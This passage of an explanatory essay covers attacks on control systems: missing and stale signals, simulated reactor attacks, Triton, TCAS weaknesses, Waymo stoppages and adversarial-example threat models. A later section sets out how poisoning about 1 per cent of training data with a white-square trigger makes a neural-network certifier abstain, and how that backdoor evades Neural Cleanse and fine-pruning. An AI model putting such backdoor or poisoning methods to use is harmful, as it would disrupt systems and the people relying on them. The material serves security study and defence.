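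|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses then one signal, three times over | 75% | 1.73 | 0.64 |
| Nine losses, then three signals | 75% | 5.16 | 0.64 |
| Three signals, then nine losses | 75% | 1.00 | 0.64 |

All three patterns have the same availability, 25 per cent, and end in the same state. Only the second breaks the safety limit. The third also contains nine losses in a row, but the three signals before them have already brought x down to 0.125, so x stays within the limit.

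High availability would not help either. A loop that misses nine signals out of 9,000 has 99.9 per cent availability, but it still crosses the limit if the nine are consecutive and x is 1 when they begin. A maximum waiting time is more useful. The loop can go eight steps without a signal if x starts at 1, but only five if x starts at 2. An engineer who wants a single fixed maximum has to choose it for the worst state in which an interruption might begin.

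Networks also lose messages without any attacker, and Cetinkaya and colleagues show how the two kinds of loss combine. For example, a radio link might lose 20 per cent of its messages to ordinary noise while an attacker can jam 65 per cent of transmissions. If the jamming is independent of the noise, some of it falls on messages that would have failed anyway. The long-run loss is then at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 72 per cent, and the loop in the example would remain stable. If the attacker can tell which messages are going to fail and jam only the others, the loss can reach 85 per cent, which is too much for the loop to remain stable.

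A better controller can tolerate far more than a simple one. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, studied a controller that contains a model of the process. When measurements stop arriving, it calculates what the state should be and bases its commands on that estimate. Each time a measurement gets through, it replaces the estimate with the measured value. Under the same limits on interruptions, with Δ as the time between transmission attempts, the loop is stable whenever

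1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1.

No controller can do better for this class of attacks, since an attacker can block every message when the total reaches 1. Feng and Tesi tested the design in simulation on the same small unstable system as De Persis and Tesi. Interruptions covered 38.8 of 50 seconds and stopped about 80 per cent of transmissions. The predicting controller kept the system stable, but the simple controller did not. In other simulations, the simple controller coped with losses of up to about 40 per cent.

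Feng and Tesi also derive a maximum waiting time from the two limits. The gap between successful measurements is never longer than Q + Δ, where

Q = (κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D).

As the total in the stability condition approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the possible gap grows without limit. Errors in the estimate can build up during the gap, so a stable loop may still perform badly. The result also assumes that measurements can go missing but commands always reach the actuators. Prediction does not help against false measurements, because the controller replaces its own estimate with whatever reading arrives.

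### The chemical reactor experiment

The theory explains when missing signals can destabilise a process, but many industrial processes are fairly steady if left alone. *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems* (Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2009) compares missing and false signals in a simulated chemical reactor of this kind. Chemicals A and C combine to form a product, D, in the presence of an inert chemical, B. The control system must maintain the production rate and keep the pressure below 3000 kPa, because higher pressure could damage the equipment or cause it to explode.

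The controller uses three sensors, which measure the product flow, the pressure, and the amount of A in the waste gas, to set three valves. The main feed valve lets in A, B and C, and its setting depends on the product flow and the pressure. A second feed valve adds more A, according to how much A is in the waste gas. A purge valve releases gas, and its setting depends on the pressure.

Huang and colleagues modelled four kinds of false signal. A min attack replaces the true signal with the lowest plausible value, and a max attack replaces it with the highest. A scaling attack multiplies the true signal by some factor, and an additive attack adds an amount to it. They kept all false values within the device's normal range, reasoning that existing fault-tolerant software would easily detect anything outside it. For denial of service, they assumed that the controller or valve keeps using the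 last value it received.

Each simulation covered 40 hours, with the attack running from hour 10 to hour 30. Except in the combined attack, Huang and colleagues interfered with one device at a time. These were the main results for pressure:

| Signal | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of A in the waste gas | False reading at the maximum | Pressure stays below 3000 kPa and the plant returns to its steady state |
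| Pressure | False reading of 0 kPa | Pressure passes 3000 kPa after about 20 hours |
| Purge valve command | Valve kept shut | Pressure rises from 2700 to 2900 kPa |
| Main feed valve command | Valve kept fully open | Pressure passes 3000 kPa in the shortest time |
| Pressure | Reading blocked | Little change |
| Pressure and product flow | Pressure reading blocked, product flow reading scaled by 0.5 | Pressure passes 3000 kPa "in a fairly short time" |

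The false pressure reading and the false purge command both close the purge valve, but only the false reading leads to an unsafe pressure. With the false command, the controller still receives the true pressure and cuts the main feed as the pressure rises. It does not cut the feed when the reading is false, because the reading does not show the rise.

Even so, the whole attack lasts 20 hours, and Huang and colleagues point out that operators would have plenty of time to notice it. In their conclusion they call the attack on the pressure sensor rapid, which doesn't fit the time they report. The attack on the main feed valve was faster, and they recommend protecting the command to that valve first and the pressure sensor as well.

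Blocking one signal had little effect because the plant was in a steady state. If the pressure has been about 2700 kPa for hours, the last reading remains close to the true value, and a controller that keeps using it will make almost the same decisions as before. Huang and colleagues found the same for every other sensor and actuator. They conclude that defenders should prioritize integrity.

The combined attack complicates that advice. Neither false readings of the product flow nor a blocked pressure sensor made the reactor unsafe alone, but the two together did. The low product reading makes the controller open the main feed valve to increase production. More material enters the reactor and the pressure rises, but the controller is still using the pressure reading from before the attack, so it neither reduces the feed nor opens the purge valve.

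In another of their simulations, the attacker reported a product flow of zero but left the pressure reading alone. The controller again increased the feed, and the pressure began to rise. This time the controller detected the rise and opened the purge valve, which wasted raw materials and raised the operating cost. A similar false signal therefore causes either a financial loss or a dangerous pressure, depending on whether the pressure signal is available.

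Huang and colleagues found that opening the purge valve was the most effective way to raise the plant's costs, because the plant then throws away more of its reactants. Opening the valve also releases pressure, which would work against an attacker who wants to cause an explosion.

These were simulations of one plant with a simple controller, and the combined attack is one of many possible pairs. False commands and missing signals have occurred together in at least one real case. Cárdenas and colleagues describe an attack in 2000 on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, by a former employee of the contractor that had installed its controls. Pumps failed to run when needed, alarms did not reach the operators, and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. Valves also opened without a command from the operators. About a million litres of sewage flooded a river,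 a park and the grounds of a hotel. The operators at first suspected leaking pipes and took months to discover that somebody was imitating the system's controllers.

### Stale data

Huang and colleagues blocked signals at a fixed time, when the plant was steady. An attacker who can watch the signals might wait until the last value the controller received is misleading. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, calls this a stale data attack. It is a denial of service on the network, but it leaves the controller using a value that no longer matches the process.

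Message authentication does not prevent an attacker from misleading a controller by interrupting its sensor signal. The last reading to arrive is genuine and unaltered, and many controllers keep using it until a new one replaces it. The attacker cannot insert a reading of their own, but by timing the interruption they can choose which genuine reading the controller keeps using.

Krotofil tested the idea on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. In one run, she interrupted the reactor's pressure sensor for ten hours, starting when the reading was slightly above its target. The controller still recorded the pressure as too high, so it kept opening the purge valve, and the real pressure fell steadily. When the signal returned, the controller signaled the valve to close completely.

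Krotofil repeated the ten-hour interruption of the same sensor at random times, and the results ranged from almost no effect to an emergency shutdown. Little happened if the last reading was close to the target, but if it was one of the lowest, the controller let the pressure build up until the plant shut down. An unusually high last reading never caused a shutdown, because the controller then released too much gas.

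The time operators had to respond differed for other sensors. Krotofil worked out the fastest possible shutdown for each by choosing the most harmful reading with hindsight. It took 39 minutes for the reactor temperature, 8.56 hours for the reactor pressure, and about 12 hours for the flow out of a separator. A real attacker has to decide without knowing whether a more harmful reading will come later, so these times are close to the worst case for that plant and controller.

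She also confirmed that a steady plant is harder to disturb. Its readings stay close to their targets, so an attacker can't find a moment when the value is very misleading. For several sensors the time to shutdown more than doubled, and for one the attack stopped working. The weak effect that Huang and colleagues found is therefore real in the steady state, but it is little evidence of what happens when a plant is starting up, changing its output or recovering from a disturbance.

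Huang and colleagues conclude that attacks on commands are generally more serious than attacks on sensors, while Krotofil found that interrupting sensors was usually more harmful than interrupting commands. The difference comes from the type of attack. A forged command can open a valve completely, but a blocked command only leaves the valve where it was, which is usually a reasonable position. A blocked sensor can do more harm, because the controller keeps correcting an error that no longer exists and may drive the valve all the way open or shut. In one comparison, the plant kept running for ten hours with a feed valve stuck in place and recovered in about five hours. When Krotofil interrupted that valve's flow sensor, the plant shut down after about three hours.

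Stale data can cause trouble on a much larger scale, even without an attacker. On 10 January 2019, continental Europe's power grid recorded its largest frequency deviation since 2006. Krotofil describes how a broken telecommunications line, which carried measurements of the power flowing between Germany and Austria, contributed to it. When the line failed on 9 January, Germany was exporting 723 megawatts because of strong winds, and the German control system kept using that figure. The wind then dropped, and Germany began to import up to 330 megawatts over the same connections. From the old export figure, the control system calculated a nonexistent surplus and reduced the power supply to correct it. The error reached about 1,000 megawatts and lasted some 44 hours.

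Operators did not notice immediately because the equipment sent a measurement only when the value changed. This saves capacity on slow links, but it makes a broken link look the same as a steady flow of power. After the incident, investigators recommended that grid operators add ways to detect frozen values. One simple method is to send a message at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, so that a missing message indicates a fault.

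As with the phantom pedestrian that stops a car, the label depends on the component. Availability failed on the telecommunications line, and integrity failed at the output of the control system, which produced prompt but wrong commands. Cárdenas and colleagues count a measurement with a false time as deception. An attacker who puts a new timestamp on an old reading violates integrity on the line itself. One who blocks all newer readings violates availability there, but the controller may respond the same way to both attacks. Krotofil argues that process data also need veracity, meaning that they truthfully represent the physical process. The usual network security measures don't guarantee this.

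### Langner's objection

Industrial security guides often reorder the three security properties, with availability first and confidentiality last. Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant, thinks this wrongly treats the protection of physical processes as ordinary information security with the priorities rearranged, and leads defenders to worry mainly about downtime.

Langner argues that an attacker who wants to damage a plant needs its control system to work. Pumps and valves can destroy equipment only if they respond to commands, so shutting down the computers that operate them would be a beginner's mistake. He illustrates this with a Tom Clancy thriller in which a hacker offers to physically ruin an oil company and, when asked whether he plans to shut down its computers, replies that he needs them.

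The reactor experiment largely supports him. A false command to a working feed valve produced an unsafe pressure fastest, and the loss of a single signal had almost no effect. A plant that focused only on keeping every device online would also have kept online the devices the attacker needed.

But missing signals can cause more than downtime. In Krotofil's experiments, the attacker forged no signals, and the controller drove the plant to its safety limits. Her results fit Langner's argument in one respect, since the controller had to be running to do any damage. They also show that "available" is too imprecise a word for a control system in which the controller and valves work but one sensor reading is hours old. Losing signals for long enough can be dangerous even with every controller switched off if the process becomes unstable when left alone, as in the one De Persis and Tesi studied.

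Putting integrity first would not solve this, because the combined attack on the reactor worked only when one signal was false and another was missing. How long a controller can rely on an old pressure reading depends on how quickly pressure can build up in that particular vessel, not on which property ranks first. Langner says defenders need this kind of engineering knowledge, and adds that protection may have to include analogue safeguards as a last line of defence. On a reactor, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure whether the electronic sensor reports a true value, a false value or nothing.

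## When stopping is safe and when it is dangerous

A loss of availability is only a loss of service if the machine has a safe stopped state and can reach it using whatever still works. Otherwise it is also a safety failure. A relief valve can serve as a last line of defence for a reactor because the reactor is harmless once the feed is closed, the pressure is released and the reaction is over. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state.

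### Fail-safe and fail-operational machines

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it enters a harmless state, usually a stop, when something fails. In a typical factory press, springs apply the brake and power holds it off, so a cut cable, a blown fuse or a crashed controller stops the ram. An attacker who blocks the control signals makes the factory lose some production but doesn't crush anyone's hand.

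Much of a chemical reactor can work the same way. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, valves kept their last position when a command went missing. A fail-safe feed valve instead has a spring that closes it when the signal is lost, so an attacker who cuts the signal stops the flow of reactants.

A fail-operational machine has to keep working after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Airliners carry several flight-control computers because they can't stop safely until they reach a runway, which may be hours away.

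Some plants need both a system that shuts down when power fails and one that keeps running. In many nuclear reactors, the control rods drop under gravity when the power fails, which ends the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, so the cooling has to keep running after the reaction stops.

A car at speed is harder to stop safely than a press but easier than an aircraft. Braking from 100 kilometres per hour at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 130 metres. During that time the brakes and steering must still work, and at least some view of the road must remain.

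Stopping one machine safely can still endanger the system it belongs to. Cardenas describes equipment that disconnects a generator from the power grid when the grid's frequency drops too low. This protects the generator but leaves the grid with less power, which lowers the frequency further. Grid operators therefore cut power to selected customers first, sparing hospitals, so that the generators can stay connected. An attacker who disconnected enough generators could black out a region even though every generator was in a safe state.

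The right failure state can also depend on the hazard. An electric lock that opens when the power fails helps people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. Cardenas points out a similar conflict in medical devices, where blocking unauthorized connections may also prevent a paramedic from connecting.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the safe stopped state is usually called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the field's vocabulary, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A stopped car still carries some risk, which depends on where it stops. A parking space is safer than a hard shoulder, which is safer than the middle lane of a motorway, but a damaged car may only be able to stop in the middle lane.

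ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "safety-related availability" for cases in which losing a function can itself create a hazard. A car's radio can safely switch off when it detects a fault, but electric brakes can't, because switching them off at speed could cause an accident.

For such functions, the standard provides for emergency operation, a limited mode that keeps the vehicle safe after a fault until it reaches a safe state. Suppose a driverless car's main computer fails on a motorway and the car needs 60 seconds to reach the hard shoulder. A small backup computer has to steer and brake for those 60 seconds, but it doesn't have to finish the journey. An attacker who can disable both computers leaves the car with no emergency operation.

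### The process and its guard

Many industrial plants have a separate safety function to stop the process. Cardenas describes the safety instrumented system, which might close a fuel valve when a sensor detects high pressure. It is one of several layers of protection, coming after ordinary controls, alarms and human operators, and before relief devices, dikes and emergency services.

A plant with a safety system has two kinds of availability. The process is available when the plant is making its product, and the safety function is available when it will act if the pressure rises. A plant can run for months with a failed safety function and still report perfect uptime. A safety function that acts without cause stops production and protects nobody, as happened at a nuclear plant where the safety systems interpreted missing data as a drop in cooling water.

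Engineers measure the two problems separately. The probability of failure on demand is the probability that the safety function fails to act when the plant needs it. A spurious trip is a shutdown that the safety function triggers when there is no danger.

The first of these is easiest to calculate for a single channel, which consists of a sensor and the logic that reads it. A dangerous undetected failure leaves the channel unable to act and gives no sign of it. Suppose that such failures occur at a rate λ of 0.000002 per hour, or one in about 57 years, and that technicians test and repair the channel once a year, so that the interval T is 8,760 hours. At time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt. Averaged over the year, this gives

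λT/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876.

The channel is therefore not working for an average of 77 hours a year without anyone knowing, and it will fail to act in about one emergency in 114.

Designers add channels to reduce this risk and then decide how many must agree before the plant shuts down. In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can order the shutdown, so the protection fails only if both are dead. The probability of that is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. In two-out-of-two voting, both channels must agree, so one dead channel is enough to prevent the shutdown, and the average is λT. In two-out-of-three voting, the protection fails when any two channels are dead. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3(λt)² and the average is (λT)².

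Suppose also that each channel falsely signals a shutdown once in ten years (s = 0.1 per year) and that technicians repair the channel within one day (r = 1/365 of a year). If a shutdown requires signals from two channels, a spurious trip occurs only if a second channel gives a false signal before technicians repair the first.

| Voting | Failure on demand | Fails in one emergency out of | Spurious trip rate | One spurious trip every |
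|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 = 0.00876 | 114 | s | 10 years |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 = 0.00010 | 9,800 | 2s | 5 years |
| Two out of two | λT = 0.0175 | 57 | 2s²r | 18,250 years |
| Two out of three | (λT)² = 0.00031 | 3,300 | 6s²r | 6,100 years |

One-out-of-two voting gives the best protection but causes the most needless shutdowns. Two-out-of-two voting almost eliminates needless shutdowns, but it protects the plant only half as well as a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting can provide most of both benefits. It fails on demand three times as often as one-out-of-two voting but trips needlessly about 1,200 times less often.

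These differences can change a plant's official rating. IEC 61508, which Cardenas calls the general safety standard for control systems, grades safety functions by their probability of failure on demand. Level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and level 3 those from 0.0001 to 0.001. By this measure alone, the single channel just qualifies for level 2, two-out-of-two voting falls to level 1, and the other two arrangements reach level 3.

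### Faults that are not independent

All these formulas assume that channels fail independently and at random. Even ordinary faults often break this assumption, because one batch of bad sensors or one careless technician can disable every channel at once. If 5 per cent of dangerous failures affect all channels together, they add about 0.05 × 0.00876, or 0.00044, to the failure probability. The total rises about fivefold for one-out-of-two voting, to 0.00053, and more than doubles for two-out-of-three voting, to 0.00072. Most of the risk then comes from shared causes, so a third or fourth identical channel would do little to reduce it.

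An attacker can look for a shared cause of failure. To stop a two-out-of-three system from acting, the attacker has to disable two channels. To force a spurious trip, the attacker has to make two channels signal a trip. Both are difficult if each channel has its own sensor, program and network connection, but if all three run the same program, a single malicious change to it can do either.

If the plant has a real emergency once every ten years and two-out-of-three voting fails in 0.00031 of them, the expected rate of accidents is 0.1 × 0.00031 per year, or one in about 33,000 years. This estimate also assumes that emergencies occur regardless of whether the guard is working, but an attacker can disable the guard first and then cause an emergency.

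Of four recent cases that involve a safety function or a safe stop, only the oldest, the Triton intrusion of 2017, was an attack.

### Triton

In 2017 intruders put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that they used it in June and August. The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, changed the software in the memory of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which are made to shut plants down in an emergency. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

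The US Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to keep a plant's safety systems from working while the systems appeared to operate normally. It alleges that the malware instead caused a fault, and the safety systems automatically shut the plant down on two occasions. No court has tested these allegations, which come from an indictment. The FBI agrees that the plant entered a safe state because several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware. MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, records that the plant stopped for more than a week.

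The attackers allegedly wanted the process to keep running while its safety function was unavailable, but the safety function worked and the process stopped. Judged by its outcome, Triton was a denial of service that caused a week of lost production, but its alleged aim makes it a safety attack, carried out by violating a program's integrity.

ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial security team, explains that a degraded safety system will not make a healthy process malfunction, because safety systems do not directly control the process. Physical harm would require a simultaneous attack on the process itself. Keeping the ordinary controls secure therefore still gives a defender some protection after the safety system is lost, unless the intruders have reached both through the same network.

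The controllers ran the same logic on three processor modules, a kind of redundancy that rates well under the voting formulas. This protects well against the failure of one module but poorly against a malicious change to the shared logic. Luck also played a part, because without bugs in the malware the controllers might have shown no sign of trouble. The spurious shutdowns cost the plant money, but the investigation that followed exposed the intruders.

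The FBI's recommendations mostly aim to make such changes harder to carry out and easier to notice. It advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and controllers in locked cabinets, and to display an alarm whenever a controller's physical key is in the position that allows reprogramming. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older controllers were still in use.

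### Collision warnings in aircraft

An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, is also a safety function, but the aircraft it protects can't stop in flight. TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend.

In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a warning published on 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes two weaknesses that correspond closely to spurious trips and failures on demand. False radio signals can make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unwanted resolution advisories. On aircraft with older transponders, someone imitating a ground station can switch resolution advisories off.

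CISA gives the false-aircraft attack a severity score of 6.1 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on availability. It gives the attack that disables advisories 8.2, with a high impact on availability and a low one on integrity. Part of the gap arises because CISA rates the second attack as less complex, so the scores do not show that a missing warning is that much more dangerous than a false one.

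A spurious trip in a plant stops the process, which is usually harmless. A false collision-avoidance advisory causes an aircraft to climb or descend, possibly towards other traffic. Disabling the advisories has no physical effect until two aircraft are on a collision course, and even then air traffic controllers and the pilots may prevent a collision. As with Triton, losing the safety system is dangerous only if something else also goes wrong.

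Nobody is known to have used either weakness against an aircraft in service. Researchers discovered them, and the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that its team produced false alerts and disabled collision avoidance on certified equipment of the kind airliners carry. CISA considers exploitation outside a laboratory unlikely because it requires very specific conditions. Airlines can fully remove the weakness that disables advisories by updating the transponder or moving to ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system. CISA had no mitigation for the weakness that lets an attacker create false aircraft.

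### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. This was not an attack. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A concentrated spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so lost connections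 may also have contributed.

The confirmation check was itself a safety measure, which Waymo had introduced during its early deployment. It worked as long as cars asked for help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, if each car asks once every five hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the company receives 100 requests an hour, which take one person 50 minutes to answer. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the company receives 3,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 25 people constantly busy. The power cut was a shared cause, like the bad batch of sensors, and it affected a whole fleet.

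A car waiting at an intersection may be reasonably safe for its passengers but bad for the city. Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is a better minimal risk condition than stopping in the intersection, but the car must still be able to drive to reach the kerb.

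Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and request help less often. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that new state rules let emergency officials order an operator to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. Such an order is useful only if the cars can still receive instructions and move. Operators will also have to protect the channel that carries these orders, since a forged one could empty a district of taxis.

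### Robotaxis that failed to stop

Waymo's trouble in November 2026, which also involved no attack, began when its cars kept going. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

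Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them, although the order applied only in California. This was the second such pause of the year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company knew of no injuries or collisions in the recent incidents. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway service from late July, but the regulator found that the cars were still entering construction zones. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

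Here the regulator removed a service to restore safety. A single car can't safely stop in the middle lane of a freeway, but a fleet can stay off freeways and still carry passengers on city streets, where Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The fleet therefore had a safe state that a single car lacked, and it reached that state through an administrative order, without emergency braking.

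Withdrawing a service can itself cause harm if passengers switch to something more dangerous. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure covers all its driverless miles, so it does not show how the cars compare on freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

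### Forcing a model to abstain

In San Francisco, too many cars happened to send requests for help at once. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies how an attacker could deliberately make a machine-learning model do much the same thing.

Their target is a certifier, a program that checks a neural network's answer by trying to prove that no small change to the input would alter it. For images, "small" means that each pixel's brightness changes by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. If the certifier finds a proof, the system uses the answer. Otherwise the model abstains, and the system uses a fallback, such as switching to a simpler model, handing over to a human or stopping.

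Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks according to what they give up. A simpler model still provides an answer, but usually a worse one, which costs integrity. A human or a stop preserves integrity at the expense of availability. If the model abstains on a share a of its inputs, the average cost of a decision is

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback.

Suppose the model takes 5 milliseconds per input and a human takes 5 seconds to handle each input the model abstains on. If the model abstains on 1 per cent of inputs, the average time per input is 0.055 seconds. At 90 per cent it is about 4.5 seconds, or 82 times as long, and a company that hired staff for the lower rate will be overwhelmed.

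To raise the abstention rate, the attacker plants a backdoor during training. The researchers tested two levels of access. In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. In the indirect attack, the attacker can only add poisoned pictures, which make up about 1 per cent of the victim's training data. These pictures have random labels and a small white square in one corner, which acts as the trigger. The random labels keep the model from becoming confident about pictures with the square, so the certifier abstains because the leading answer isn't clearly ahead of the others.

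The table shows the share of predictions that the certifier could guarantee in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Clean model, with trigger | Attacked model, no trigger | Attacked model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, poisoned data, ordinary training, ε = 0.02 | 88.3% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Traffic signs, poisoned data, training designed for certification, ε = 0.005 | 83.0% | 82.2% | 40.8% |
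| Handwritten digits, attacker controls training, ε = 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.1% | 0.0% |

A developer who tests the attacked models on ordinary pictures would see almost nothing wrong. In the last experiment, the attacker also trained the model to keep answering correctly, and it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the digits that carried the trigger. The system could not use any of these answers because the certifier failed to certify them, so this was almost purely an availability attack.

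That drop of 95 percentage points, the largest in the paper, occurred only when the attacker controlled the training, although the abstract attributes it to poisoning 1 per cent of the data. Poisoned data alone lowered the certified share by up to about 85 points.

Training the digit model specifically for certification did not protect it from the backdoor. When the victim trained it this way at ε = 0.05, the certifier could still guarantee 93.6 per cent of predictions on poisoned pictures. But averaged over the five values of ε tested, models trained this way classified only 8.8 per cent of those pictures correctly. A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, even if it is wrong. Here the backdoor caused confident errors instead of abstentions, so the system remained available but lost integrity.

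Existing defences against backdoors did little better. Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection look for a trigger that pushes the model towards one particular answer. This trigger doesn't do that, and neither method detected it. A third defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. With three quarters of the neurons in one layer removed, the certifier could guarantee 38 per cent of predictions when the trigger was present, compared with 91 per cent when it was absent.

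The experiments used small networks and simple images, and certifiers of this kind struggle with larger networks even without an attack. On traffic signs with ordinary training, the certifier could guarantee only 46.7 per cent of a clean model's predictions at ε = 0.005, so a car that depended on it would abstain more than half the time even with no attacker. Any system that hands difficult cases to a fallback, whether or not it uses a certifier, gives an attacker a reason to create difficult cases. The fallback could be a remote operator, a driver or a robot's decision to halt after a false warning.

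Lorenz and colleagues recommend designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, since an attacker can trigger it constantly even though tests on ordinary data will rarely do so. For a driverless taxi company, that could mean enough staff for a citywide power cut, or cars that can park themselves without contacting staff. Where designers can't avoid abstention, the researchers want a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force it.

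A moving machine would need that limit to cover consecutive abstentions as well as their overall share, as with lost signals in a control loop. If a car were travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and its vision model abstained for 1 per cent of an hour in a single stretch, the car would travel a kilometre without a usable view of the road.

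## Threat models that limit the attacker to physically plausible actions

Nobody can guarantee a limit on forced abstentions unless the threat model limits what the attacker can do. An attacker who can rewrite a car's software can make its vision model abstain on every image, whatever the car's design. Someone who builds a wall across the road can stop any car, but that doesn't show a flaw in the car.

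A useful threat model therefore lists what the attacker cannot do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) want the rules to be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly began by limiting how the attacker could change pixels.

### Small changes to pixels

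An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the usual version, the attacker receives a picture x, drawn at random from a collection, and may add a small change δ to its pixel values. The Lp norm measures the size of the change:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches the largest change to any single pixel, which researchers call the L∞ norm. The attacker looks for the most damaging change within a budget ε:

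maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and the loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. If ε is 8 under the L∞ norm and brightness runs from 0 to 255, the attacker may make each pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker, which most people would hardly notice.

The rule that an attacker's change to the input must have a small norm is easy to state and gives researchers a common test for their defences. Gilmer and colleagues found it in well over fifty papers, but they could not find a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody can see. The norm is also a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but the norm of the change is large because a dark pixel replaces a light one at every sharp edge.

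Real attackers usually have more freedom than this. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of it:

- An indistinguishable change is one that nobody can detect by comparing the result with the original.
- A content-preserving change may be obvious. Somebody who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture as long as viewers can follow the fight.
- A non-suspicious input only has to look real. Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards accept as a face.
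- A content-constrained input has to carry a particular payload, such as the advertisement in a spam message.
- An unconstrained input can be anything. A thief with a stolen phone can hold any object in front of its face-recognition camera.

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers already have to prepare for signs that are down, because the wind blows them over.

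The pixel rule also lets the attacker set pixel values directly, which few people can do in somebody else's camera. A person on the pavement can change an object, but the values that reach the model then depend on distance, weather, the lens and the camera's processing.

### Changing objects instead of numbers

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this difficulty. They call the set of real objects the problem space, and the lists of numbers that a model works on the feature space. A function φ turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). An attacker may calculate that the features x + δ would fool the model, but then has to find a real change T that produces them. The usual result is

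φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects. In malicious phone apps, which Pierazzi and colleagues studied, copying a harmless function into an app also brings in the other code that the function needs. A sticker on a road sign adds an edge and a reflection along with the intended colour.

They ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints. The roadside examples in this table are illustrations.

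| Constraint | Mathematical form | Example for boxes beside a road |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T belongs to a stated set of changes | The attacker can move boxes but cannot repaint the road |
| Preserved semantics | z and T(z) give the same result in every chosen test | The lane is still wide enough for the car |
| Plausibility | π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π by a person | The boxes look like ordinary rubbish |
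| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected processing step A | The effect survives noise filtering and image compression |

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose. Such a feature-space attack does not guarantee a real one, because there may be no real object with the required features. A successful attack on edited pictures is therefore a reason to look for a real attack, but does not show that one exists.

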